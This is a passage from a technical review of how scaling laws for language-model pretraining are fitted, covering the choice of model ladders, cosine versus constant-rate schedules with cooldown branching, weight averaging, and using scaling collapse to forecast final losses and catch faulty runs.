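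The formula can also be wrong in other ways. *Skaling* (2026) refitted several laws to the cheaper runs in the Farseer data and forecast 112 of the most expensive ones. The additive law L(N,D) from Hoffmann and colleagues had an average ARE of about 2.3%, while a law with a different form reached 0.60%. The additive law's error was highest, at 3.47%, for models near the best number of tokens per parameter, where a developer would most want a good forecast. For those models, a power law fitted separately at each fixed number of tokens per parameter had the lowest error, 0.77%. This is close to the straight-line case above. But such a law covers only one ratio, so it cannot help a developer choose how to split compute between parameters and tokens.

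### How many models, and how large

According to the calculation, a fit might fail because it has too few runs, covers too short a range or uses the wrong formula. Choshen and colleagues studied the first two problems in practice. For each family of models, they varied the number of models in the fit, the size of the largest one and the share of each model's training tokens used, and compared the errors. They then drew contours of equal compute and marked the sets of runs that reached errors of 15%, 10% and 5% with the least compute.

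Along these contours, many small, partly trained models often gave better forecasts than a few large ones, as the formula predicts when noise dominates. Larger models helped, but only weakly and irregularly. In the GPT, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough for an error below 10%. In Pythia, the smallest models were poor predictors, but fits to the others could forecast a model 34 times larger reasonably well.

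Choshen and colleagues recommend training at least five models, which can be small. Confidence intervals suggest a similar minimum for fitting a straight line. The standard error is multiplied by 12.7 to get a 95% interval with three runs, 4.3 with four, 3.2 with five and 2.8 with six, so extra runs help much less after the fifth. Choshen and colleagues advise against repeating the same size with different seeds, because a new size averages out random variation just as well and adds information about scale. Using different sizes also gives the developer a chance to notice a curve, which the repeated runs in design C do not.

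Using more compute to add a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, as happened with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The largest model is at the end of the size range, where a run has the most weight in the forecast, so the slope changes a great deal if that model's loss is unusually high or low. The error increased less when the fit included more models.

Bad runs of this kind seem to be uncommon but not negligible. Van der Wal and colleagues found two clear outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs, both at 410 million parameters, the largest size in the study. Both runs' losses spiked during training, and they ended with lower accuracy than the other eight runs of that size. The researchers could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy from statistics of the model's parameters until about 120,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when stopping it would save little compute.

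It is also hard to find a bad run by checking how well the other runs predict it. Choshen and colleagues left out one model size at a time, forecast it from the others, and found that the sizes hardest to forecast were not the ones making the fitted law less accurate. In 58% of cases, removing the hardest size from the fit gave a worse forecast of the real target than removing any other. One plausible reason is that the models at the ends of the range are both the hardest to predict from the rest and the most useful to keep, as the largest run is in design A.

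The errors in these families are rarely below 4%, much larger than the fractions of a percent in the calculation above. This is probably in part because Choshen and colleagues fitted five constants instead of two and used runs that nobody had planned for the purpose. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about a carefully planned ladder. The researchers could not find a general rule for the best use of compute because the families covered such different ranges of size, and they left open how to space the models.

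### Where the compute should go

In Lourie and colleagues' plan, a few expensive runs at the top of the range outweigh many cheap ones below, which seems to contradict the preference for many small models. But they are concerned with error from poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, to which their small models were very sensitive. When they drew the settings at random, 7.9% of the runs with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. A small run with poor settings lies above the true frontier, and averaging it with others does not remove this error, so the developer has to search for good settings and keep the best result.

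For this kind of error, Lourie and colleagues calculate how to divide a compute budget from the weight of each size and the number of random trials it needs, assuming that tuning gets easier as models grow. Their example has four sizes, each run takes four times the compute of one at the size below, and the target is one step beyond the largest. The largest size then gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the next largest but 3.2 times as much compute, and the smallest size still gets the most runs. Design C also puts most of its runs at the small sizes and most of its compute at the large ones, so the two recommendations are more similar than they seem. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested their plan experimentally.

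Lourie and colleagues could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 random settings per model size. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Training 256 models at each of their four small sizes would therefore take about a third of the compute of the large run. After an even larger search, a law fitted to these four sizes predicted the losses of a model with 268 million parameters, eight times the largest in the fit, with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character.

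To compare normalization layers, they used three widely spaced model sizes, with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They fitted the law to the smaller two, which are enough to determine a straight line, and checked it against the largest. Design C does not include a check of the formula.

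## Taking several data points from one run

So far, we have used only the final loss from each run. If a run's checkpoints also gave accurate losses for shorter runs, a developer could fit the token term of L(N,D) from one run per model size. But most developers lower the learning rate gradually over the whole planned length of a run, so the loss at a checkpoint may not match the final loss of a run planned to end there.

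### Why a mid-run loss is too high

The usual choice is the cosine schedule. After a short warmup, the learning rate η falls from its peak to a low final value along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current step and T is the planned number of steps. As *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out, T affects the learning rate at every step. If the final rate is 10% of the peak, which is common, a run planned for T steps is still at 97% of its peak rate at step T/8, 87% at T/4 and 55% at T/2. A run planned for T/2 steps has trained on the same number of tokens by step T/2, but its rate has already fallen to 10% of the peak.

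A simple model shows why the learning rate affects when the loss falls. Suppose the loss is ½hx² for a single parameter x, and the measured gradient is hx plus random noise with variance σ², because each step uses only a small sample of the text. With learning rate η, each step changes x to (1 − ηh)x minus η times the noise. If η is constant, x keeps fluctuating around zero with a variance that approaches ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), so for small ηh the average loss stays about ησ²/4 above the minimum. Halving the rate halves this excess. But a low rate from the start would make training slow, because x moves towards zero by only a fraction ηh per step. It is better to start with a high rate and lower it at the end to reduce the effect of the noise, so the loss of a real run drops late.

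Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, trained the same model on cosine schedules of several lengths. At each step count they checked, the run planned to end there had the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same, which is why they trained each model size several times from scratch. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tested a much wider range of lengths with a 150-million-parameter model, tuning a separate cosine schedule for each length from about 20 to about 640 tokens per parameter. The schedule tuned for the longest run did poorly at the shorter lengths.

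Training past the end of a cosine schedule does not work well either. By then the learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss spike.

Mid-run losses make a fit overstate the benefit of training on more tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling* gives a token penalty of 0.458 at 10 billion tokens and 0.356 at 20 billion, so doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.103. Suppose the loss at 10 billion comes from a checkpoint of the longer run and is 0.05 too high. Doubling the tokens then appears to lower the loss by 0.153, about 50% more, and the fitted law will recommend too many tokens per parameter.

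An excess that was the same for every model and length would do less harm, because the fit would absorb it into the floor E. Hägele and colleagues cite two studies, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, which found that a constant learning rate still gives the right ratio of tokens to parameters, although the losses are too high. Cosine checkpoints lack this advantage because their excess is large mid-run and gone at the end.

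### Using the checkpoints anyway

A developer who cannot rerun anything may have only the checkpoints of finished runs. Choshen and colleagues tested whether these are enough to estimate a scaling law, using losses from 1.9 million training steps across 485 models in more than 40 families. They fitted L(N,D) to different shares of each run's checkpoints, from all of them to only the last 10%, and compared the ARE on the largest model.

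Fits that used only the end of training were significantly worse, and rarely the best for any family. If a family has five models that all trained on the same number of tokens, their final losses cover only one value of D, so no fit can separate the token penalty B/D^β from the floor. Earlier checkpoints add other values of D, even if their losses are slightly wrong.

The very beginning of a run is an exception, because the loss often spikes or rises there and L(N,D) does not describe that phase. When Choshen and colleagues dropped the data points from the first 10 billion tokens, the ARE for the OPT and Pythia families fell from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. Dropping fewer gave noisier results, and dropping more made little difference.

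Their test is a weak check for the learning-rate problem, however, because the target also consisted mostly of mid-run checkpoints. Any bias that the schedule adds to the smaller models' checkpoints is probably present in the target too. The result supports using checkpoints to forecast the learning curve of a bigger model trained in the same way. It is much weaker evidence that the fitted law gives the right loss for a run planned for a different length, or the right split between parameters and tokens. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible, and suggest that future laws include it.

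### Holding the rate constant and branching off

A better solution, for a developer who can still choose the schedule, is one that does not depend on the length of the run until near its end. With N_total steps in all, of which the last N_decay form the cooldown, the learning rate is

- η_max · n/N_warmup during the warmup,
- η_max from then until step N_total − N_decay,
- η_max · f(u) during the cooldown, where u rises from 0 to 1.

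For a linear cooldown, f(u) = 1 − u. Hägele and colleagues also propose f(u) = 1 − √u, which falls faster at first. A quarter of the way through the cooldown, the learning rate is at 75% of its peak with the linear schedule and 50% with the square-root one.

With a constant learning rate, runs of different lengths are identical until their cooldowns begin. A developer can therefore train the model once, in a run called the trunk, and save a checkpoint at each point where a shorter run would start its cooldown. From each checkpoint, a short separate run lowers the learning rate to zero and gives the loss for that length, while the trunk continues at the full rate.

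Zhai and colleagues trained vision models with this schedule in 2022, and Hu and colleagues later applied it to language models under the name warmup-stable-decay. Hägele and colleagues then argued for using it in scaling-law experiments. Their argument depends on the cooled-down branches reaching the same loss as separate cosine runs.

In their main comparison, they tuned the peak learning rate for both schedules, and a 210-million-parameter model with a linear cooldown over the last 20% of steps reached almost exactly the same loss as with cosine at several run lengths. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.23 on common benchmarks with the 1 − √u cooldown and 46.26 with cosine. At 8 billion parameters, their budget allowed only one short comparison, in which the losses again matched.

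The 1 − √u cooldown gave a lower loss than cosine in long runs, but the cosine schedule in that comparison only decayed to 10% of its peak learning rate. Cosine caught up when it decayed to zero. So the cooldown's main advantage is that it allows branching, rather than that it trains better models.

The length of the cooldown affects both accuracy and compute. For a 124-million-parameter model, the branches overtook cosine once the cooldown took up 10% to 20% of the steps, and the gains levelled off at around 20%. In a run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of just 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched cosine. The share needed seems to fall as runs get longer, because the cooldown's effect depends on its number of steps rather than its share of the run. A developer who uses 5% for every run length therefore risks cooling the shortest runs too little, which would make their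 losses too high and tokens again look more valuable than they are.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to weather forecasting in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, using models with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters. They trained each model once and ran a cooldown at each compute budget it reached, from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. They first compared 5% cooldowns with separate cosine runs of a 115-million-parameter model. The cooldowns gave lower losses at every length, including when they swept the learning rate separately for each schedule. Cooldowns longer than 5% gained little.

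Their law failed for larger runs. Two models trained with 5 and 37.5 times the largest budget in the fit stopped improving before they reached the predicted loss. These models went through the same weather records about 6 and 14 times, and their training and validation losses suggest overfitting, so the cooldowns are probably not the cause.

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found that constant-rate runs with a cooldown and a naively tuned learning rate sometimes did worse than well-tuned cosine runs with the same compute (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). It still used the constant-rate schedule for its smaller model, Laguna XS.2, after fitting a separate law for the learning rate.

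### What branching saves

The longest run costs T however the developer gets the other data points. A shorter length costs its full length if it starts from scratch, but only its cooldown if it branches off the trunk. If the cooldown is a share c of each length, the total is

cost = T + c · (sum of the shorter lengths)

For four lengths, each double the last, and a 20% cooldown:

| Length | Branch starts at | Cost from scratch | Cost with branching |
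|---|---|---|---|
| T/8 | 0.1T | 0.125T | 0.025T |
| T/4 | 0.2T | 0.25T | 0.05T |
| T/2 | 0.4T | 0.5T | 0.1T |
| T | 0.8T | T | T |
| Total | | 1.875T | 1.175T |

Branching saves 37% of the compute here, and a 5% cooldown would raise the saving to 44%. The saving cannot reach half when each length is double the previous one, because the shorter lengths then add up to less than T. The saving is larger when the lengths are close together. Ten evenly spaced lengths from T/10 to T take 5.5T of compute from scratch but 1.9T with branching and 20% cooldowns, a saving of 65%.

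Hägele and colleagues tested this on eight model sizes from 33 million to 360 million parameters, each at three lengths of roughly 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. The cosine version needed 24 runs from scratch. The branched version needed 8 trunks and their cooldowns, and its final losses were almost identical to those of the cosine runs. They report that branching saved about half the compute and half the GPU hours. Estimating compute as 6ND from the run lengths they list gives a saving of about 45%.

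They also estimated that 10% cooldowns would have cut Hoffmann and colleagues' compute from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOPs, assuming every model was trained for 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. The formula gives 25 + 0.1 × 45 = 29.5 tokens per parameter, which is 42% of the 70 needed for separate runs and matches their estimate. But Hoffmann and colleagues' first experiment used a 16-fold range of lengths, and four lengths spaced evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale would save only about a third of the compute.

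Branching does not reduce the compute needed for the largest run. In the six-by-six grid described earlier, 20% cooldowns cut total compute by 39%, which raises the share used by the largest model's longest run from 26% to 43%.

The saving also shrinks if the developer later decides to train for longer. Meterez and colleagues note that the compute spent on a cooldown is lost when training continues, because the trunk has to resume from the checkpoint before the cooldown. Extending a run from T to 2T with 20% cooldowns takes another 1.2T, which is still less than the 2T needed to start again.

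Data points from one trunk are also not independent. They share the same initial weights and most of the same text in the same order, so if the trunk goes unusually badly, every branch that leaves it after the trouble starts is likely to be bad too. The standard errors in the previous section assume that runs vary independently. Four branches from one trunk show well how the loss falls with tokens, but they average out much less of the random variation than four separate runs would. Treating them as separate runs in a fit will make the estimated standard error too small.

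### When the best learning rate depends on the length

The arithmetic assumes that one constant rate suits every length, but longer runs do better with a lower rate. The reason is a trade-off between distance and noise. In a simplified form of the bound that Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, use, the gap to the best possible loss after T steps is at most

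a/(ηT) + bη

The first term is the distance still to cover, which shrinks with more or larger steps. The second is the noise, which grows with step size. Their sum is smallest at η = √(a/(bT)), so the best learning rate falls as 1/√T. A run eight times longer would need about 35% of the original learning rate.

The bound applies to convex problems and plain stochastic gradient descent, neither of which describes language-model training. But Schaipp and colleagues found that it reproduced the shape of real loss curves, including the sudden drop during the cooldown.

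Poolside measured the effect directly. Its researchers trained models of four sizes, with 0.3 billion to 2.2 billion active parameters, at six learning rates each, and took losses from cooldowns at five token budgets between 30 billion and 480 billion. For each size and budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best rate, then fitted a power law to those best rates:

best rate ∝ N^(−0.464) · D^(−0.266)

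Here N is the number of active parameters and D includes the cooldown. In this law, making a run eight times longer lowers the best rate by 42%, a smaller change than the theory implies. Doubling the model's size lowers it by 27%. Using the same constant rate for the whole grid therefore makes the rate too high or too low for some of the models.

The resulting error is small but systematic, so repeating the runs will not average it out. Schaipp and colleagues tuned the learning rate of 124-million- and 210-million-parameter models for 50,000 steps, then extended the runs to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Keeping the old rate left the loss about 0.01 higher than lowering it did, and making up that difference would have taken 6% to 7% more training. The difference is about the size of the random variation between runs of such small models, but it matters more for large ones. Under the refitted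 law, a difference of 0.01 at 10^23 FLOPs would take about 30% more compute to make up.

The direction of the error depends on which run length the developer tuned the rate for. A rate tuned for the shortest runs makes the longest runs look worse than they should, so extra tokens seem less valuable. A rate tuned for the longest runs has the opposite effect.

One fix is to lower the trunk's learning rate as it gets longer. Schaipp and colleagues calculated that, with 20% cooldowns, the rate after the first branch point should drop to 0.525 times its original value for a run twice as long, and to 0.375 times for a run four times as long. The trunk up to that point remains usable, and their extended runs with this change produced the 0.01 improvement. However, one trunk can't use the best rate for both longer lengths, because they require different rates after the first branch point.

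Poolside avoids this problem by training several trunks at different rates and finding the best rate for each length. This takes much more compute, because Poolside needed six trunks for every model size.

A short cooldown can also raise the final loss. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026), a theoretical study of a much simpler problem, proves that with a fully tuned learning rate, the best schedule decays linearly over the whole run. Schaipp and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their bound. In their 124-million-parameter experiment, a linear decay over nearly the whole run ended at a loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. A schedule that falls from the start does not allow branching, so if the final model uses one, a law fitted to branches will probably forecast a slightly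 higher loss than the model reaches, by 0.4% in this experiment.

### Averaging weights instead of cooling down

The noise that a cooldown removes comes from the parameters bouncing around a good solution. Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints from the same run also cancels much of this noise, without further training. Hägele and colleagues found some support for this picture when they evaluated models on the straight line between a model's parameters before and after its cooldown. The loss fell smoothly along the line, so the two models lie in the same basin. *WSM* (2025) develops a theoretical link between averaging and decay, and proposes a way to convert a decay schedule into a set of averaging weights.

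If averages could fully replace cooldowns, the four lengths in the table would cost T instead of 1.175T. The evidence on this is mixed.

Hägele and colleagues averaged the weights over windows of 500 steps and combined neighbouring windows where that helped. Averages of up to 2,500 steps worked best. Averaging lowered the loss of a constant-rate run considerably, but not to the level of a real cooldown, and in the scaling study the averaged models were slightly worse than the cosine ones. Averaging weights in the middle of a cosine run gave losses close to those of shorter cosine runs. A developer with old cosine runs and enough saved checkpoints could therefore use averaging to correct the mid-run losses, which Choshen and colleagues fitted uncorrected.

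In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi and colleagues (2025) tried to replace learning-rate decay with weight averaging on AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. Even after heavy tuning, the results were consistently worse than with decay.

Meterez and colleagues got a better result by letting the averaging window grow with the run. They used an exponential moving average, which gives recent steps more weight. *SwaFlow* (2026), a later study that uses the same method, defines the average so that at step t it keeps a share 2^(−f/t) of its old value. The weight of a past step therefore halves every t/f steps, which is always 1% of the training so far when f = 100.

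With this kind of average, a single constant-rate run of a 150-million-parameter model stayed close to the separately tuned cosine runs from a base length of 20 tokens per parameter up to 32 times that length. A 300-million-parameter model did the same up to 16 times the base length. But Meterez and colleagues chose the settings for these runs after seeing which settings best matched the cosine results. When they instead chose the settings that did best at four times the base length, the averages still stayed close to the cosine results at longer lengths but did worse at the shortest.

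*SwaFlow* also shows how large the error in an uncorrected constant-rate loss can be. Its language model has 3 billion parameters and, unlike most, does not predict tokens one after another. Averaging saved states after training lowered the model's held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968. A law fitted to the raw losses would therefore have carried an error of nearly 4%, and possibly more, since the study did not compare the average with a cooldown.

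ByteDance's Seed team tested averaging at a larger scale in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). The team took a checkpoint at 1.4 trillion tokens from a model with 1.3 billion active parameters and trained it for another 250 billion tokens, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints did better than the decaying run at first and about as well later. The team compared benchmark scores rather than loss, so the result is weaker evidence that averaged checkpoints can be used to fit a scaling law.

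The team's results also show why averaging is harder in short runs. Ten checkpoints spaced 8 billion tokens apart worked well for this model, while a model with 10 billion active parameters needed a spacing of about 80 billion. After only 204 billion tokens, averaging the smaller model's checkpoints at spacings of 16 billion or more gave worse results than not averaging, probably because the average included checkpoints from early training, when the weights were still changing quickly.

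Averaging is thus least reliable at the shortest lengths, but those lengths also take the least compute to cool down. In the table, the cooldowns for T/8 and T/4 together take 0.075T. A developer could run those two and use an average only at T/2, for a total of 1.075T. The developer can also check the averaging by comparing the loss from the cooldown at T with the loss of an average taken from the end of the trunk.

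## Predicting the end of a run from its first part

Cooldown branches reduce the compute needed for the shorter runs in a fit, but training the largest model to the end still takes most of the compute. The developer can save more by stopping that run early and predicting its final loss.

### Training the target for 30% of its run

The most direct method does without a ladder. The developer starts training the large model itself, stops part-way and extrapolates its learning curve in tokens. N does not change during a run, so the size penalty in L(N,D) is a constant that joins the floor, and only three unknown constants remain:

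L(D) = c + B/D^β, where c = E + A/N^α

Choshen and colleagues tested such forecasts on the models in their collection. The forecasts were useful, but reliable ones needed up to 30% of the full run. Under the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.73 at 30% of its run and 2.53 at the end, so the extrapolation has to predict a further fall of 0.20.

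A decaying learning rate adds a further fall that the number of tokens does not explain. Suppose the developer knows β and fits c and B to the losses at 10% and 30% of the run. With the refitted β, the forecast is

L(100%) = 1.72 · L(30%) − 0.72 · L(10%)

The two weights add up to 1, so if the still-high learning rate leaves both losses 0.05 above what runs planned to end at those points would reach, the forecast is also 0.05 too high, or 2% of the final loss. The first 30% of the curve contains little information about the size of the late drop. In the convex bound that Schaipp and colleagues use, the drop is clear only if the gradients stay large late in training, which the developer cannot yet observe.

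A developer can measure the drop by running a cooldown from the stopping point, or take it from a smaller model that has finished training. Using the smaller model depends on a regularity called scaling collapse.

### Scaling collapse

The learning curves of small and large models cover different ranges of compute and loss, but a simple rescaling removes most of the difference. Let x be the fraction of the run completed and L(x) the loss at that point. The rescaled loss is

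ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L_off) / (L(1) − L_off)

where L_off, the offset, is a constant subtracted from every loss. Every rescaled curve ends at 1 by construction. Under the right training settings, the curves of different model sizes also agree before the end, and this agreement is scaling collapse.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict the next pixel in small images or the next move in chess games. They used the irreducible loss as the offset. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves for different model sizes differed about as much as repeated runs of a single size. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less than repeated runs did for up to the last half of training.

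The agreement can be this close because the formula divides each curve by the run's own final loss. A run with an unusually high loss late in training will probably also end high, so much of the random variation cancels. The remaining noise builds up between x and the end of the run, and it shrinks as the learning rate falls. If a developer stops a run at x and divides its reducible loss by ℓ(x) from a small model to forecast the final value, the relative error of the forecast is the gap between the two rescaled curves at x. At 30% of a run, the learning rate is usually still high, so the forecast's error is unlikely to be smaller than the variation between seeds.

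*Abra* (2026) reports the same regularity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. After the first 15% of training, the family's rescaled curves differed by no more than the variation between seeds.

### Why the curves coincide

The simplest case is a constant learning rate, where each point in a run is also the end of a shorter run, so L(N,D) applies throughout. At fraction x, the reducible loss is

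A/N^α + B/(xD)^β

If every model trains on the best number of tokens for its size, the final token penalty is always α/β times the size penalty. The size penalty then cancels from the rescaled loss:

ℓ(x) = (1 + (α/β) · x^(−β)) / (1 + α/β)

N no longer appears, so models of all sizes share one curve. With the refitted constants, ℓ(0.3) is 1.27, so the reducible loss at 30% of a run is 27% above its final value for a model of any size. Qiu and colleagues also proved that the curves can coincide fully only if the frontier is a power law after the offset is subtracted, which makes the irreducible loss the natural offset.

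When the learning rate decays, the curves no longer follow power laws, but they still coincide. Qiu and colleagues explain this with gradient noise. As in the earlier one-parameter example, the noise adds an excess loss roughly proportional to the learning rate times the noise variance. They measured that variance and found that its ratio to the reducible loss depends on x but hardly on model size. A schedule therefore multiplies every model's reducible loss by about the same factor at the same x, and the factor cancels. With one fitted constant, they predicted the curves for several schedules, model sizes and run lengths.

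### What has to stay the same

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested which settings affect the shape of the curve, using about 600 learning curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that curves collapse if the models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, learning-rate schedule and optimizer timescale.

A model that trains on many tokens per parameter makes most of its progress early in the run, and then its loss flattens out. If α and β are both 0.35 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, a run at that ratio has a reducible loss 26% above its final value when it is 30% complete, compared with 16% for a run at 234 tokens per parameter. A developer who used the first run's loss curve to forecast the second would underestimate its final reducible loss by about 8%.

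Many published model families do not meet this condition. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as the models grow. The same is true of Meta's Llama 2, and Bergsma and colleagues show that its rescaled curves do not coincide. When the condition fails, a developer can use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that extrapolates curves without assuming a common shape.

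The schedule, including the warmup, has to be the same function of x for every model. Bergsma and colleagues capped the warmup at 375 million tokens in Celerity, their family of five models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, so it took up a smaller share of the longer runs. They attribute small early mismatches at 20 tokens per parameter to this cap.

The timescale comes from AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a setting called weight decay. The weights are therefore a running average of recent updates, with a memory of about 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the number of steps in the run, T, gives the timescale

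τ = 1/(ηλT)

Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size one at a time in models with 610 million parameters. Runs with the same timescale τ had very similar loss curves, whichever setting had changed. When the learning rate decays to zero, a shorter τ produces a larger drop in loss late in the run.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* provides related evidence from runs of one model size. The effective learning rate measures the step size relative to the size of the weights. When 1-billion-parameter models were trained with rising and falling learning rates but the same effective rate as a constant-rate run, their loss curves differed from that run's by only 0.002 on average.

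The rescaled curves are sensitive to mistakes in how training settings change with model size. Qiu and colleagues normally adjusted the learning rate and initial weights to each model's width. When they used one learning rate for all widths, the curves separated, even among small models with almost identical final losses. The curves also separated when training tokens grew as N^1.2 rather than N^1.02, which had the best exponent.

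### Which offset to use

Research teams disagree about whether to subtract an offset. Qiu and colleagues got the best agreement by subtracting the irreducible loss, while Bergsma and colleagues got it by dividing each curve by its final loss without subtracting anything.

A calculation with the refitted law shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the law holds at every point of every run. A developer stops the ladder's 8-billion-parameter model at 30% of its run and uses the complete curve of a smaller model to forecast the larger model's final loss, which would have been 2.157. The table gives the forecast error.

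| Offset | Reference with 1 billion parameters | Reference with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (1.817) | −0.06% | −0.02% |
| 0.05 below the irreducible loss | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| Zero | −3.3% | −0.9% |

Setting the floor 0.05 too low causes much less error here than in a forecast for a larger model, where the error was between 0.7% and 0.9%, because the partial run already covers most of the fall in loss and the reference is only needed to estimate the rest. The choice of offset also matters less when the reference is close in size to the target.

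By this calculation, a zero offset should work badly, yet it worked best on the real curves of Bergsma and colleagues. Gradient noise may be the reason. Qiu and colleagues point out that, in theory, the noise should scale with the total loss, not just the reducible part. The part of a curve that comes from noise would then line up best with a zero offset, and the rest would line up best with an offset equal to the irreducible loss. If so, the best offset lies between the two, and fitting it is safer than assuming a value.

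### Stopping hyperparameter sweeps early

Bergsma and colleagues used collapse to choose training settings for large models without finishing every run. For each candidate setting, they need the rescaled loss curve of a small model trained with the same schedule, timescale and tokens per parameter. They train the large model for part of its run with each setting, then find the final loss that makes its partial curve line up best with the small model's. They choose the setting with the lowest predicted final loss. The small runs take little compute, since training a model with 111 million parameters takes about 1/235 of the compute needed for one with 1.7 billion at the same number of tokens per parameter.

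They also fitted a formula for the shape, so that a developer with many old small runs does not need a new reference for every setting:

ℓ(x) ∝ ((1 + ε₁)/(x + ε₁))^m + b · (η(x) + ε₂)^q

Here η(x) is the learning rate as a share of its peak. The first term describes steady improvement with more tokens, and the second describes the noise that disappears as the learning rate falls. The value of m is 0.05, and two small constants, ε₁ = 0.001 and ε₂ = 0.1, keep the formula stable at the ends of the run. The coefficient b is a power law in τ, and q is a power law in tokens per parameter. Dividing by the formula's value at x = 1 makes the curve end at 1.

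Bergsma and colleagues fitted the formula to 112 curves from 111-million-parameter models and tested it on larger ones, ignoring the first 20% of each run. The average error was 1.07% at 610 million parameters, 0.66% at 1.7 billion and 0.54% at 3.3 billion. They suggest that the error fell with size because longer runs have smoother curves and the larger models had fewer extreme settings. The formula covers only schedules in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

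In a sweep of weight decay for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method used the first 30% of training to choose a setting with almost the same final loss as the true best. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough. Picking the run with the lowest loss at the stopping point also worked early in the larger model's sweep but failed for the smaller model. If a developer tries five settings, stops them all at 30% and continues only the winner, the sweep takes the compute of 2.2 full runs instead of 5, or 1.4 if the runs stop at 10%.

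In sweeps of the batch size, developers usually keep weight decay constant, so the timescale τ changes with the batch size and the curves cross. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in the same order throughout training, so a developer could choose the best batch size 25% of the way through the run without forecasting.

A scaling-law fit needs each run's final loss, which is harder to predict than which run will do best. In three of four sweeps, the predicted final losses were much more accurate than estimates that simply used the loss at the stopping point. The exception was a sweep that included a run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a very large batch. The loss of that run was so noisy for the first 60% of training that its curve could not be aligned well with the reference. Loss spikes also make curves hard to align.

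### Deviation as a fault alarm

Because well-trained models share a curve, a run that leaves it probably has a fault. In one Celerity model, with 1.8 billion parameters and 234 tokens per parameter, the training loss visibly rose only after 90% of the run. When Bergsma and colleagues compared its curve with that of the 500-million-parameter model, they saw that the two had begun to diverge near 60%, when the job had restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The cause was a numerical fault in the loss code that appeared only at certain batch sizes per device. After they fixed it and restarted from before the divergence, the run closely followed the smaller model's curve.

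The final loss is unknown during a run, so for the comparison Bergsma and colleagues substituted the value that best aligned the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. A fault that begins earlier could distort this alignment and be harder to see.

The alarm can help a developer fitting a scaling law catch a bad run before including it in the fit. A gap that opens at 60% of the run also gives an earlier warning than the parameter statistics in the PolyPythias study, which became reliable only late in training. The developer should also track held-out loss. In the larger Celerity models trained at 234 tokens per parameter, training loss dropped below the shared curve late in the run, while held-out loss stayed in line with projections.

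### A law for every point in every run

Collapse gives the shape of a learning curve, and a scaling law gives the level at which it ends. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, a study from Meta, combine the two. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the final loss depends only on compute and can be written as E + K·C^(−g). Putting this into the rescaling formula and solving for the loss gives

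L(x,C) = (1 − Φ(x)) · L_off + Φ(x) · (E + K·C^(−g))

Φ(x) is the rescaled curve that all sizes share, so Φ(1) = 1. At the end of a run, the law reduces to the usual scaling law.

Bu and colleagues also changed the rescaling. They fit the offset L_off instead of fixing it, and they start measuring progress at a step T_off, after the initial phase of training:

t = T_off + x(T − T_off)

The first few hundred steps follow a different course from the rest and take up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Across four combinations of learning rate and weight decay, fitting T_off reduced the mean squared mismatch between the rescaled curves by a factor of 27 to 220.

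#### The joint fit

The fit uses the complete curves of several smaller models and has three steps:

1. *Find the offsets.* For each trial pair of T_off and L_off, rescale all the curves and take their average as Φ. Keep the pair that makes the curves differ least from that average.
2. *Project each run to its end.* Every point on a curve now implies a value for the run's final loss. Average these values, giving each point the weight Φ(x)².
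3. *Fit the law.* Fit E, K and g to the projected final losses. For any given g, ordinary least squares gives E and K directly, so the only search is over g.

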